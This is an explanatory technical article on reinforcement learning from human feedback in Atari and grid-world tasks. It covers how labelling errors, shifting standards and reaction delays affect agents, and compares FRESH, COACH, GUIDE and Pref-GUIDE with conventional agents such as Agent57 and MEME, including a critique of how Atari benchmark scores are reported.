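The FRESH experiments used only human labels, so they don't show how much human mistakes lower the agent's performance. The Atari experiments with clip comparisons do, because the researchers repeated them with synthetic labels, which always agree with the game's score.

### People compared with a perfect labeller

On most games, human labels did about as well as synthetic labels or slightly worse. The table lists the games where the difference was clear.

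| Game | Human labels did | Study | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enduro | Better | Christiano and colleagues | People rewarded any progress towards overtaking |
| BeamRider | Better | Ibarz and colleagues | People's choices probably contained useful hints |
| Qbert | Worse | Christiano and colleagues | Short clips may be confusing and hard to judge |
| Breakout | Worse | Ibarz and colleagues | People cared more about hitting the ball than scoring |
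| Pong | Worse | Ibarz and colleagues | People cared more about hitting the ball than scoring |
| Montezuma's Revenge | Worse | Ibarz and colleagues | People marked down deaths, and wrong labels do more harm in this game |

Some of these differences may be due to chance, since so few runs used human labels. In Qbert, the agent that Christiano and colleagues trained on human labels never beat the first level. Ibarz and colleagues' agent, which also learned from demonstrations, did about as well with human labels as with synthetic ones. People missed small differences, such as whether the agent had covered one tile or two, but the learned reward still matched the score well over 1,000 steps.

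The instructions people receive also matter. Christiano and colleagues told labellers to prefer clips in which Ant, a simulated walking robot, stood upright, and human labels then clearly outperformed synthetic ones.

### Random mistakes

In the Atari games, 5,500 human labels often worked about as well as 3,300 synthetic ones. Christiano and colleagues suggest several causes, including mistakes, disagreements between contractors, and an uneven pace of labelling that concentrated the labels on a narrow part of the game. Random mistakes alone could explain a loss of this size. If people pick the wrong clip in a fraction ε of comparisons, a true preference probability *P* appears in the labels as

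$$P' = (1-2\varepsilon)\,P + \varepsilon$$

With a 10 per cent error rate (ε = 0.1), a 90 per cent preference appears as 82 per cent in the labels, and an even choice still appears even. The better clip still wins most comparisons, so enough labels will give the right ranking. But the difference between clips is harder to detect. As a rough rule, each label is worth (1 − 2ε)² of a perfect one, so 5,500 labels are worth about 3,500 perfect ones.

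Ibarz and colleagues observed error rates of 5 to 10 per cent among their annotators. Their reward model assumes that 10 per cent of answers are random, which accounts for an error rate of only 5 per cent, because half of the random answers would be correct by chance.

To test the effect of labeling mistakes, Ibarz and colleagues had the program that supplies synthetic labels give wrong answers at several rates. At the rates observed in people, mistakes made little difference in most games but did serious harm in Montezuma's Revenge. Random mistakes therefore cannot explain much of the poor results from human labels in Breakout and Pong. The annotators' preference for hitting the ball is the more likely cause.

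Montezuma's Revenge is probably so sensitive to labelling errors because points are rare. Suppose the agent scores no points in either clip in 95 per cent of the pairs. Only 340 of 6,800 pairs would then have a real winner. If annotators named a winner in 5 per cent of the tied pairs, they would add 323 false preferences, almost as many as the real ones.

Random errors have a similar effect on scores for whole episodes. Elahi, Oguchienti and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level and Episodic Human Feedback*, using a small grid world where the agent must collect three coins and reach a goal. A simulated trainer scored each episode once, at the end, on a scale of four or six levels. The more scores the researchers replaced with random ones, the more slowly the agent learned. On a scale from 0 to 3, replacing 10 per cent of the scores lowers the average for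 a perfect episode from 3 to 2.85 and raises the average for a complete failure from 0 to 0.15. The perfect episode still scores far higher on average, so the agent needs more episodes but learns the right goal.

These calculations assume that people make mistakes equally often on easy and hard cases. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* uses a more realistic form of noise for its simulated comparisons. It adds noise to the rewards before comparing them, so most wrong labels fall on pairs of clips with nearly equal rewards. These mistakes should do less harm than confusing a very good clip with a very bad one.

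### Praise that depends on the agent's skill

People can also contradict themselves without making a mistake. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) showed this in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*. They asked people recruited online to train a virtual dog to walk to a yellow square by the shortest route that avoided green squares. After every step, the trainer gave feedback on a slider from −50 (severe punishment) to 50 (high praise).

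The researchers had scripted the dog's behaviour. In the first two episodes, it walked straight through the green squares, took a safe detour, or took the best route, depending on the group. In the third episode it always took the detour, so every trainer saw the same first step.

| Dog's behaviour in the first two episodes | Average rating of the same step | Median rating |
|---|---|---|
| Walked through the green squares | +9.8 | +24 |
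| Took the detour | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Took the best route | −10.8 | −18 |

Trainers tended to praise the step if it was an improvement and to punish it otherwise. Individual ratings varied widely, but the first group differed significantly from the other two. Earlier studies found that people give less feedback as training goes on, which could be due to fatigue, but fatigue can't explain this result because each person trained the dog for only three short episodes. The researchers told the trainers in advance how good their dog was, so the effect might be weaker when people have to judge this for themselves.

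MacGlashan and colleagues argue that such ratings resemble the advantage, which measures how much better or worse an action is than the agent's usual behaviour. Suppose a bowler can make a poor throw that knocks down 2 pins, a medium one that knocks down 6, or a good one that knocks down 9. A trainer who rates each throw by its advantage gives these ratings:

| Agent's usual throw | Rating of poor throw | Rating of medium throw | Rating of good throw |
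|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 0 | +4 | +7 |
| Medium | −4 | 0 | +3 |
| Good | −7 | −3 | 0 |

The medium throw earns praise early on, no reaction once it is routine, and disapproval after the agent has learned something better.

A feedback model like Deep TAMER's, which predicts one fixed rating per action, averages these ratings. Suppose the medium throw gets 30 ratings of +4 early on and 10 ratings of −3 near the end, which average 2.25. The good throw gets 5 ratings of +3 when it is new and 35 ratings of 0 once it is routine, which average about 0.4. The model then predicts a higher rating for the medium throw, so the agent goes back to it, although every rating made sense when the trainer gave it.

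MacGlashan and colleagues' method, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), uses each rating to adjust the policy directly:

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\, f\, \nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

θ stands for the adjustable numbers that determine the policy, *f* is the rating, and α sets the size of the adjustment. A positive rating makes the action more likely, a negative one less likely, and a zero changes nothing. COACH never averages old ratings with new ones. In the example, the agent learns the medium throw from the early praise and unlearns it from the later disapproval, while the zeros leave the good throw in place.

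The researchers tried COACH on a small wheeled robot that chose an action every 33 milliseconds. The program applied each rating to what the robot had done 0.2 seconds earlier, to allow for the trainer's reaction time, and gave some of the credit to older actions. The robot learned five behaviours, such as following a ball, in under two minutes each. With TAMER, it learned only the three simpler ones and tended to forget what it had learned earlier.

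In one test, the trainer taught a TAMER robot to stay still when it saw a ball, using many rapid rewards that added up to a large rating. Later, the trainer gave it a single reward for staying still, and it started moving. This reward was smaller than the earlier total, so it lowered the predicted rating for staying still below the one for moving forward. The example shows the problem clearly, but the trainer was one of the researchers, and the study reports no scores for the two methods.

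MacGlashan and colleagues show that COACH's basic update rule reaches a local optimum if the ratings equal the advantages. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* shows that COACH can still behave sub-optimally with such ratings, and proposes a variant that provably converges. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) extends COACH to learn from raw screens in Minecraft.

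COACH has a more basic drawback for Atari. Christiano and colleagues point out that it learns only while a person is giving feedback, which seems infeasible for games that take thousands of hours of practice. To practise without a person, an agent needs a stored model of the feedback, and old labels then become a problem again. Their Atari system trains its reward model on only the latest 3,000 labels, so outdated ones eventually drop out, whereas FRESH retrains on all of its labels. FRESH's trainers judge whether an action is right in its situation, which should not depend on the agent's skill. However, the people in the dog experiment also had a fixed goal and still judged the dog by its improvement.

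### Comparing ratings given close together

In GUIDE, by Zhang and colleagues, a person watches the agent and rates it continuously by moving the mouse up or down a scale. The program adds the current rating to the game's reward. After ten minutes, a network trained on these ratings provides them in the person's place for another ten.

Fifty people with no experience of the tasks each trained agents on a modified version of Bowling and on two maze games, in which the agent had to find a treasure or catch an opponent. In Bowling, GUIDE did only slightly better than DDPG, a standard algorithm that learned from the game's reward alone. In the mazes, GUIDE agents trained by the 15 people who scored highest on cognitive tests had success rates up to 30 per cent higher than DDPG's. Averaged over all 50 people, GUIDE still beat DDPG, but by less.

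To allow for slow reactions, the program shifted every rating back by two seconds in Bowling and by one second in the mazes. The researchers chose these delays by trying the games themselves and used the same delays for everyone. People with faster reflexes trained better agents in the chasing game, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to a better match between ratings and actions. If someone takes 1.5 seconds to react, a one-second shift leaves all their ratings half a second late, and collecting more ratings does not correct this.

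*Pref-GUIDE* reuses the ratings from these 50 people. It found that the same person often gave very different ratings to nearly identical moments at least 100 steps apart. It attributes this to people rewarding any attempt at first and expecting results later.

Suppose someone rates wandering through the maze at 0.6 early on and at 0.1 later, when heading for the treasure earns 0.3. A model that averages the ratings gives wandering 0.35 and ranks it above heading for the treasure. If the program compares only ratings given within the same few seconds, it correctly ranks heading for the treasure higher. The bowling table shows why this works. The ratings change from row to row, but the good throw is always 3 points above the medium one, because subtracting two advantages in the same situation cancels out the value of the agent's usual behaviour.

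*Pref-GUIDE* compares all 45 pairs among ten consecutive ratings, which cover five seconds, and counts a pair as a tie if the ratings differ by less than 5 per cent of the scale. It trains a reward model on these comparisons, and the agent then continues learning from that model without the person. When the ratings came from the 15 people who scored highest on the cognitive tests, these agents did better than GUIDE's on all three tasks. When all 50 people were included, they did slightly worse than GUIDE's in the treasure game. Comparing nearby ratings removes the effect of slow changes in a person's standards, but it doesn't correct for carelessness from one second to the next.

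The voting version of *Pref-GUIDE* takes a vote on each pair from all 50 people's models and uses the average as the label for a new reward model. It outperformed GUIDE and the single-person version in every comparison. In both mazes, it also outperformed a detailed reward written by experts.

Voting takes far more human effort, though. At ten minutes per person, each maze took more than eight hours of feedback, compared with ten minutes for a single-person model. One model trained on everyone's data together is a fairer comparison, and it did better than voting in Bowling but not in the mazes. Averaging the votes worked better than following the majority, which would treat a 26 to 24 split the same as a unanimous vote.

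### Combining different kinds of feedback

Combining several kinds of feedback can also help, since each has its own weaknesses. *MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) learns one reward function from comparisons, ratings, demonstrations and "stop" signals, which mark when a supervisor loses patience and interrupts the agent. For each kind of feedback, a formula gives its probability under a given reward function. The program then looks for rewards that make all the feedback probable together, and estimates how uncertain each reward is.

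The researchers tested this by corrupting one kind of simulated feedback at a time, without adjusting the formulas to account for it. Agents that relied only on the corrupted kind kept as little as 10 per cent of their normal performance in two grid worlds. Agents that used all four kinds kept at least 90 per cent when the comparisons, ratings or stop signals were corrupted.

Corrupted demonstrations were the exception and cut performance to 38 to 50 per cent of normal. In these grid worlds, the agents had only one demonstration, along with 64 comparisons, 64 ratings and 256 stop signals. The formula treats each step of a demonstration as a nearly optimal choice, so one unreliable demonstration can apparently outweigh hundreds of other judgements. Extra sources of feedback therefore protect the agent only if the program doesn't give too much weight to an unreliable one.

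### Which errors an ensemble can reveal

An ensemble handles isolated labeling mistakes well. Suppose FRESH has two labels for some type of screen, one right and one wrong, and each head has an even chance of training on each label. On average, a quarter of the heads train only on the right label and a quarter only on the wrong one, so the heads are likely to disagree and the agent gets no bonus. With twenty labels, two of them wrong, nearly every head trains on a clear majority of right labels, so the mistakes do no harm.

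Changing standards are harder to detect. Suppose a person calls a type of screen good 40 times early in training and bad 40 times later. Each head learns from about 20 labels of each kind and predicts a probability near 0.5. Because each head's labels are chosen at random, the heads' predictions vary with a standard deviation of about 0.06, which is above FRESH's limit of 0.02 for states. If the person gives 400 labels of each kind, the standard deviation falls to about 0.018, and FRESH accepts the prediction.

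When a person changes their mind, the network's heads all make similar predictions, as if the person were undecided. Training one network on the older labels and another on the newer ones would reveal the change. Random masks can't reveal it because they give every head a mixture of older and newer labels.

If all the labels share a bias, such as a preference for hitting the ball over scoring, every member of an ensemble learns it, so the ensemble cannot reveal it. Ratings that are always half a second late cause the same problem, because each member learns to credit the same wrong moments. Labels from a vision-language model could have this problem too, because a model that misreads one screen will probably misread similar ones in the same way.

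Training a separate model on each person's labels, as *Pref-GUIDE* does, can reveal a bias that only some people have, but not one that they all share, for example because they followed the same misleading instructions.

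## How do these methods compare with deep reinforcement learning on Atari?

FRESH averaged 187 points in Bowling, with a best score above 200, and −4,400 in Skiing. Xiao and colleagues trained it five times on each game, with new starting weights and new human feedback each time.

Xiao and colleagues compared these averages with the scores of a human expert and three conventional algorithms. FRESH builds on one of these, double DQN. Rainbow combines double DQN with several other improvements to DQN, and IMPALA gathers experience from many copies of the game at once. The researchers took the algorithms' best final scores from other papers rather than training the algorithms themselves. In Bowling, double DQN had scored 70.5 and the other two less, even after more than 100 million frames, while FRESH beat the human expert by 21.4 per cent. In Skiing, FRESH roughly matched the expert, and the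 conventional algorithms again did badly.

Xiao and colleagues also had the feedback model play without DQN. Comparing it with FRESH is better controlled than the other comparisons because both use the same labels. FRESH did better in Skiing, so training with DQN added something beyond the labels. For Bowling, they plot the feedback model's score but don't report the number. Deep TAMER, which also acts directly on predicted ratings, reached about 180 there after 15 minutes of feedback, only seven points less than FRESH. Most of FRESH's lead over double DQN in Bowling may therefore come from the human judgements themselves, and little from combining them with the game's points.

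### Scores on a human scale

A point in Bowling is worth far more than a point in Skiing, so researchers usually rescale scores before comparing games. The *human-normalised score* is

$$\text{HNS} = \frac{\text{agent} - \text{random}}{\text{human} - \text{random}}$$

Random play scores 0 and the human reference scores 100 per cent. Badia and colleagues give references of 23.1 (random) and 160.7 (human) for Bowling, and −17,098 and −4,337 for Skiing. On this scale, FRESH scores

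$$\frac{187-23.1}{160.7-23.1} \approx 119\% \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{-4400+17098}{-4337+17098} \approx 99.5\%$$

In Bowling, Deep TAMER scores about 114 per cent and double DQN 34 per cent.

The result depends on which human score serves as the reference. Xiao and colleagues used a score of about 154 for Bowling, which would raise FRESH from 119 to 125 per cent. The highest possible percentage also varies by game. A perfect 300 in Bowling is 201 per cent, so an agent can beat the human reference and still miss many pins. A perfect run in Skiing is only 108 per cent.

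The Skiing scores are easier to understand as times. A perfect run scores −3,272 and takes about 500 steps of four frames each, or 33 seconds at the console's 60 frames per second, so one point must be a hundredth of a second. Missing a gate adds five seconds, which lowers the score by 500 points. FRESH's average is 11 seconds worse than a perfect run, about the same as missing two gates on an otherwise nearly perfect descent.

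### Conventional agents catch up

Agent57 appeared in March 2020, two months before Xiao and colleagues presented FRESH at a conference. Agent57 scored 251 in Bowling and −4,203 in Skiing without human feedback.

Like FRESH, Agent57 adds a bonus to the game's reward, but the bonus is for novelty. The agent earns more for reaching screens unlike those it has already seen in the current game, and more again if such screens have been rare throughout training. It learns 32 policies at once, each with its own reward:

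$$r_j = r_e + \beta_j\, r_{\text{novelty}}$$

The weight βⱼ ranges from 0 to 0.3, and each policy has its own discount factor, between 0.99 and 0.9999. Before each game, a controller picks one of the policies, favouring those that have recently earned high scores. In Skiing it soon settled on a high discount factor. The controller chooses policies by the game's own score and can pick one with no bonus, so a misleading bonus does less lasting harm than in FRESH, where the weights stay fixed.

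Agent57 needed an enormous amount of practice. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues, 2022) introduced a successor called MEME that needs far less. MEME uses each recorded game to train all 32 of its policies, whereas Agent57 trains only the policy that played it. MEME also calculates its learning targets with the current network instead of an older copy, so information about a reward spreads faster. To keep this stable, it skips an update if an estimate is already far from the older copy's and the update would push it further away. In tests on eight games, performance fell most when these last two changes were removed together.

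The table lists the scores and the data each agent needed. Both MEME rows and the first Agent57 row come from Kapturowski and colleagues. Badia and colleagues report the results for MuZero, which plans ahead using a learned model of the game.

| Agent | Bowling | Skiing | Practice per game | Human input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double DQN | 70.5 | – | over 100 million frames | none |
| Deep TAMER | about 180 | – | about 18,000 steps | 15 minutes, about 1,000 ratings |
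| FRESH | 187 | −4,400 | under 30 million frames (estimate) | 500 labels in Bowling and 5,000 in Skiing, plus later sessions |
| Agent57 | 34 | −25,261 | 1 billion frames | none |
| Agent57 | 251 | −4,203 | 90 billion frames | none |
| MuZero | 260 | −29,968 | 20 billion frames | none |
| MEME | 262 | −3,402 | 200 million frames | none |
| MEME | 262 | −3,273 | 1 billion frames | none |

Xiao and colleagues do not report how many frames FRESH used, so the figure in the table is an upper limit. The learning curves in Xiao's 2021 thesis cover about 175 games of Bowling and 1,400 of Skiing, and the first labels came from another 100 games of random play in each. At the usual limit of 30 minutes per game, 275 games of Bowling total fewer than 30 million frames. A very slow run in Skiing takes about 4,500 steps of four frames each, so 1,500 games total at most about 27 million frames.

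FRESH no longer has the best score in either game. MEME beats it by 75 points in Bowling, and MEME's Skiing score after a billion frames is one point short of perfect. But FRESH may still need less training. Agent57 had learned almost nothing about either game after a billion frames, and it passed the human reference in Skiing after 78 billion. MEME passed it 721 times faster, or after about 108 million frames. FRESH came within half a percentage point of the same reference in under 30 million.

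### Why other agents still fail

MEME's success does not mean that conventional algorithms in general have solved these games. *Recurrent Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Have to Be Slow* (Clark, Evers and Hare, 2025) lists scores for six agents after 200 million frames. BTR (Beyond The Rainbow) builds on Rainbow and can train on a desktop computer. RISE, the paper's own method, gives BTR a memory of the last 160 observations. DreamerV3 learns a model of the game and trains inside it.

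| Agent | Bowling | Human-normalised | Skiing | Human-normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 30 | 5% | −16,282 | 6% |
| Rainbow | 43 | 14% | −29,269 | −95% |
| BTR | 47 | 17% | −8,286 | 69% |
| BTR with RISE | 31 | 6% | −9,682 | 58% |
| DreamerV3 | 250 | 165% | −29,965 | −101% |
| MEME | 265 | 176% | −3,339 | 108% |

Rainbow, DreamerV3 and MuZero score near −30,000, which is worse than random play. A run of 4,500 steps lasts 300 seconds, and that time alone would score −30,000, so their skiers probably hardly move.

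For Rainbow, the discount factor offers an explanation. Suppose that clipping turns the reward into −1 at every step. The discounted return of a run of *n* steps is then

$$-\sum_{t=0}^{n-1}\gamma^t = -\frac{1-\gamma^n}{1-\gamma}$$

With a discount factor γ of 0.99, a fast run of 500 steps has a return of −99.3 and a run of 4,500 steps has −100. The agent gains less than one per cent by hurrying, and small errors in its estimates can easily hide that difference. With γ at 0.997, the returns are −259 and −333, so the advantage of finishing quickly is clear. Clark and colleagues list a discount factor of 0.99 for Rainbow and 0.997 for BTR, and BTR's skier does get down the slope. Its score is close to the −8,272 that an otherwise perfect run would earn with ten missed gates. Clipped rewards hardly penalise missed gates, so they teach the agent to ski down quickly even if it misses some. DreamerV3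 and MuZero learn differently and may stall for other reasons.

Changing the discount factor can solve much of the problem in Skiing without any human labels. Badia and colleagues tested this with R2D2, a relative of DQN that has a memory and learns from many games played in parallel. R2D2 scored −10,784 with a longer training window and −4,596, close to FRESH's score, with a discount factor of 0.9999. That discount factor made R2D2 unstable across the full set of games, so Agent57 chooses its discount factor separately for each game. Human labels may therefore have made up for settings that suit most Atari games but not Skiing.

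Clipping may also explain some of the low Bowling scores. With every scoring turn worth 1, the agent has little reason to aim well. DQN, Rainbow and both versions of BTR clip rewards, and their scores of 30 to 47 work out to between three and five points per turn. Agent57 compresses large values without making them equal, using the function

$$h(x) = \operatorname{sign}(x)\left(\sqrt{|x|+1}-1\right) + 0.001\,x$$

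which turns 1 into 0.42 and 9 into 2.17. This can't be the whole explanation, because Agent57 still scored only 34 after a billion frames. But FRESH clips rewards too, so its agent has to learn the difference between a poor throw and a good one mainly from the labels. A double DQN without clipping would be a more informative baseline than the published one.

### Programs written by coding agents

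In *Learning Beyond Gradients*, Weng (2026) had Codex, a coding agent running GPT-5.4, write programs that play Atari games without a neural network. The agent wrote a program, ran it, studied its scores and replays, and changed the code.

In Breakout, an early version stalled at 387 points because the ball entered a loop in which it hit no new bricks. The coding agent found the loop in the replay and made the paddle hit the ball slightly off-centre whenever the score had not risen for a while. This raised the score to 507. Better handling of fast, low balls raised it to 839, and later changes raised it to 864, the maximum. These versions read the ball's position from the console's memory. A version that used only the screen also reached 864, after 14,504 steps of play, but it started from the strategy developed in the earlier versions.

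Weng repeated the process on all 57 games, for a total of 342 runs. The results were uneven, but after about a million steps, the median human-normalised score was far above that of agents trained for the same number of steps with PPO, a standard deep reinforcement learning algorithm.

No person labelled anything in these runs, but the programs still depended on human knowledge. GPT-5.4 learned from text written by people, which probably described how a ball bounces and how Breakout works. Counting game frames leaves out both the effort of acquiring that knowledge and the time a FRESH trainer spends labelling.

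Language models do much less well when they play directly from the screen. *AtariBench* (Fu, Huo and colleagues, 2026) tested models that can read images, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, on 20 games that did not include Bowling or Skiing. The game paused while the model chose its next actions, so slow models were not at a disadvantage. Even so, PPO agents, each trained on a single game, came first in 14 of the 16 games where they were available. The models often misjudged which way an object was moving. Newer models may do better, but this weakness also matters for methods that use such models to give feedback in place of a person, because a model that misjudges the ball's direction in Breakout or Pong will give unreliable labels.

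### Sticky actions

In Montezuma's Revenge, one of Weng's programs scored 400 points by playing a fixed sequence of 86 moves, using almost no information from the screen. This works because the Atari emulator is deterministic, so the same actions from the same starting point always lead to the same result. An agent can therefore get a high score by memorising a successful run, without learning how to respond if anything changes.

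Machado and colleagues proposed *sticky actions* in 2018 to prevent this. At each frame, the emulator ignores the agent's new action with a fixed probability, usually 25 per cent, and repeats the previous one. If a memorised run contains 20 changes of action, the chance that they all take effect on time is 0.75²⁰, or about one in 315. The agent therefore has to use what is on the screen to correct for the delays.

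Bowling rewards memorisation more than most games because every turn starts the same way. Xiao and colleagues do not mention sticky actions, so part of FRESH's score might come from repeating one good throw exactly. The same is true of Deep TAMER. Badia and colleagues switched sticky actions off for Agent57. Kapturowski and colleagues tested MEME both ways, and after 200 million frames it scored 262 in Bowling without sticky actions and 265 with them. Sticky actions evidently need not lower the score of an agent that responds to the screen. Clark and colleagues used them for every agent in their comparison, so the agents that failed in their table were playing a slightly harder version of the games than Agent57 did.

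### Best scores, final scores and few runs

Published scores also differ in when the researchers measured them. Badia and colleagues averaged each agent's runs and reported the highest average it reached during training. Clark and colleagues reported the score at the end. An agent's measured average goes up and down even when its play does not change, so the highest of many measurements tends to overstate how well it plays. If the average varies randomly with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest of ten independent measurements will be about 15 points too high.

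Agents can also get worse with more training. With sticky actions, MEME averaged 265 in Bowling after 200 million frames but only 213 after a billion, with a standard deviation of 66 between runs. Reporting only the best score would hide this decline. Xiao and colleagues used final scores for the conventional algorithms but do not say when in training they measured FRESH's score of 187.

An average over a few runs can be misleading even at a fixed time. Badia and colleagues gave R2D2 the same kind of controller as Agent57 and tested it on Bowling. Over three runs, it averaged 162, almost exactly the human reference, with a standard deviation of 100. Two runs near 230 and one no better than random play would produce these figures, so it may be that none of the runs scored close to the human reference.

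In 2021, Agarwal and colleagues recommended that researchers report a range of plausible averages instead of a single number. Resampling the runs is one way to get this range. Suppose the five FRESH runs in Bowling had scored 160, 175, 190, 200 and 210, which average 187. A program draws five scores at random from this list, allowing repeats, and averages them. It repeats this thousands of times, and the middle 95 per cent of the averages form the interval, here about 171 to 202. Deep TAMER's 180 is well inside that interval, so with runs like these the seven-point difference between the methods would mean little. With only five runs, the true uncertainty is probably even larger.

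Agarwal and colleagues also recommended the *interquartile mean* for combining scores from many games. It leaves out the highest and lowest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. If eight runs score 5, 80, 90, 100, 110, 120, 130 and 2,000 per cent, the ordinary mean is 329 per cent but the interquartile mean is 105 per cent. MuZero reached 27,469 per cent in Beam Rider, which alone adds 482 percentage points to its mean over 57 games.

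The interquartile mean can hide poor results in games like Bowling and Skiing. Most descendants of DQN do badly in these games, so their scores tend to fall in the lowest quarter, which the calculation discards. Adding RISE to BTR raised the interquartile mean on Atari by 35.6 per cent, even though it lowered the average score in both games. Badia and colleagues use the *capped mean*, which counts scores above 100 per cent as 100 and those below 0 as 0. By this measure, MuZero falls to 90 per cent, while Agent57 gets 100 because it beats the human reference in every game. Scores for individual games are still necessary whichever mean is used.

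### A comparison that favours FRESH

Xiao and colleagues chose Bowling and Skiing because conventional algorithms did badly in them. These games are a sensible first test because human feedback has the most room to help there, but the results are weak evidence about Atari in general. According to Clark and colleagues, Rainbow beats the human reference in 40 of the 57 games, and BTR does so in 49. In those games, labels from an ordinary player might add nothing or even hold the agent back. Kapturowski and colleagues had a similar advantage in Skiing, since it was one of the eight games they used to tune MEME's settings, but not in Bowling, which wasn't.

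By design, only FRESH received human information about the game, so beating double DQN does not show that FRESH uses this information well. Any sensible use of the same person's time might have beaten an agent without that information. FRESH also subtracted reward when the screen hardly changed, a hand-written hint that the conventional algorithms did not have.

The baseline scores come from other papers, so the settings, the rules for ending a game, or the way of measuring the score may also have differed. Xiao and colleagues did not report a run of their own double DQN without the labels, which would have kept everything else the same and shown how much of the improvement was due to the labels. That run probably would not have overturned the result in Bowling, because double DQN still scored far lower than FRESH after much more practice.

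The preference-learning experiments by Christiano and colleagues and by Ibarz and colleagues used other games, so Bowling is the only game that allows even a rough comparison between FRESH and another human-feedback method.

### What a fair test would need

A fair test would train all the agents with the same code, for the same number of frames and with sticky actions. Each agent in the table below would be used to answer a different question.

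| Agent | What the person does | What the comparison with FRESH would show |
|---|---|---|
| Double DQN, same settings | Nothing | How much the labels help |
| Double DQN without clipping and with a high discount factor | Nothing | Whether better settings would make the labels unnecessary |
| Double DQN with a novelty bonus | Nothing | Whether an automatic bonus would do as well |
| DQN with demonstrations | Plays the game | Whether judging is a better use of time than playing |
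| Feedback model alone | Labels recordings | What practice adds to the labels |

The novelty bonus alone would probably be a weak baseline in Skiing. When Badia and colleagues tested an agent with the bonus but not Agent57's controller, it scored −19,818, worse than random play. With the controller, which could raise the discount factor, it scored −4,052. The difficulty in Skiing is working out much later which gates the skier missed, not reaching new parts of the slope, since gravity pulls the skier downhill. The bonus would be a much stronger baseline in a game such as Montezuma's Revenge, where finding any points at all is hard.

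The most demanding comparison would be with learning from demonstrations, provided that the researchers count the person's time. Xiao and colleagues do not report how long their labeling took. The contractors who compared clips for Christiano and colleagues took three to five seconds per answer. At that speed, FRESH's first 500 labels for Bowling would take 25 to 42 minutes, and the first 5,000 for Skiing would take four to seven hours. Judging a single action may be faster, but the trainer also has to watch the recordings. In four hours, a person could play more than 300 runs of Skiing. An agent that started with recordings of 300 decent runs might match or beat FRESH, but nobody has tested this.

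For a useful comparison, researchers would plot the score against both the number of frames and the minutes of human work. Deep TAMER might score higher at 15 minutes and FRESH at two hours. Someone could then choose a method based on which resource is scarce. A laboratory with a fast emulator can run hundreds of millions of frames and may prefer MEME, which needs no human work. A robot cannot practise that much, so a few hours of labelling could be worthwhile.

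The number of games is the hardest part to get right. If each run takes four hours of labelling, five runs on each of 57 games would take 1,140 hours. Clark and colleagues ran many of their smaller tests on a recommended subset of five games, and using that subset here would take 100 hours. Choosing the games before seeing any results would matter more than testing all 57.

A strong conventional agent could also replace the human trainer in most of the games. MEME estimates the value of every action, so a program could label an action "good" if it has the highest estimated value and "bad" otherwise. Researchers could then test FRESH on all 57 games, with any number of labels and any rate of mistakes, before repeating the experiment with people on a few of them. Such labels would be far more consistent than a person's, so the results would show how well FRESH can work with good feedback. Researchers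 could then use the human experiment to measure how much of that performance remains with real trainers.
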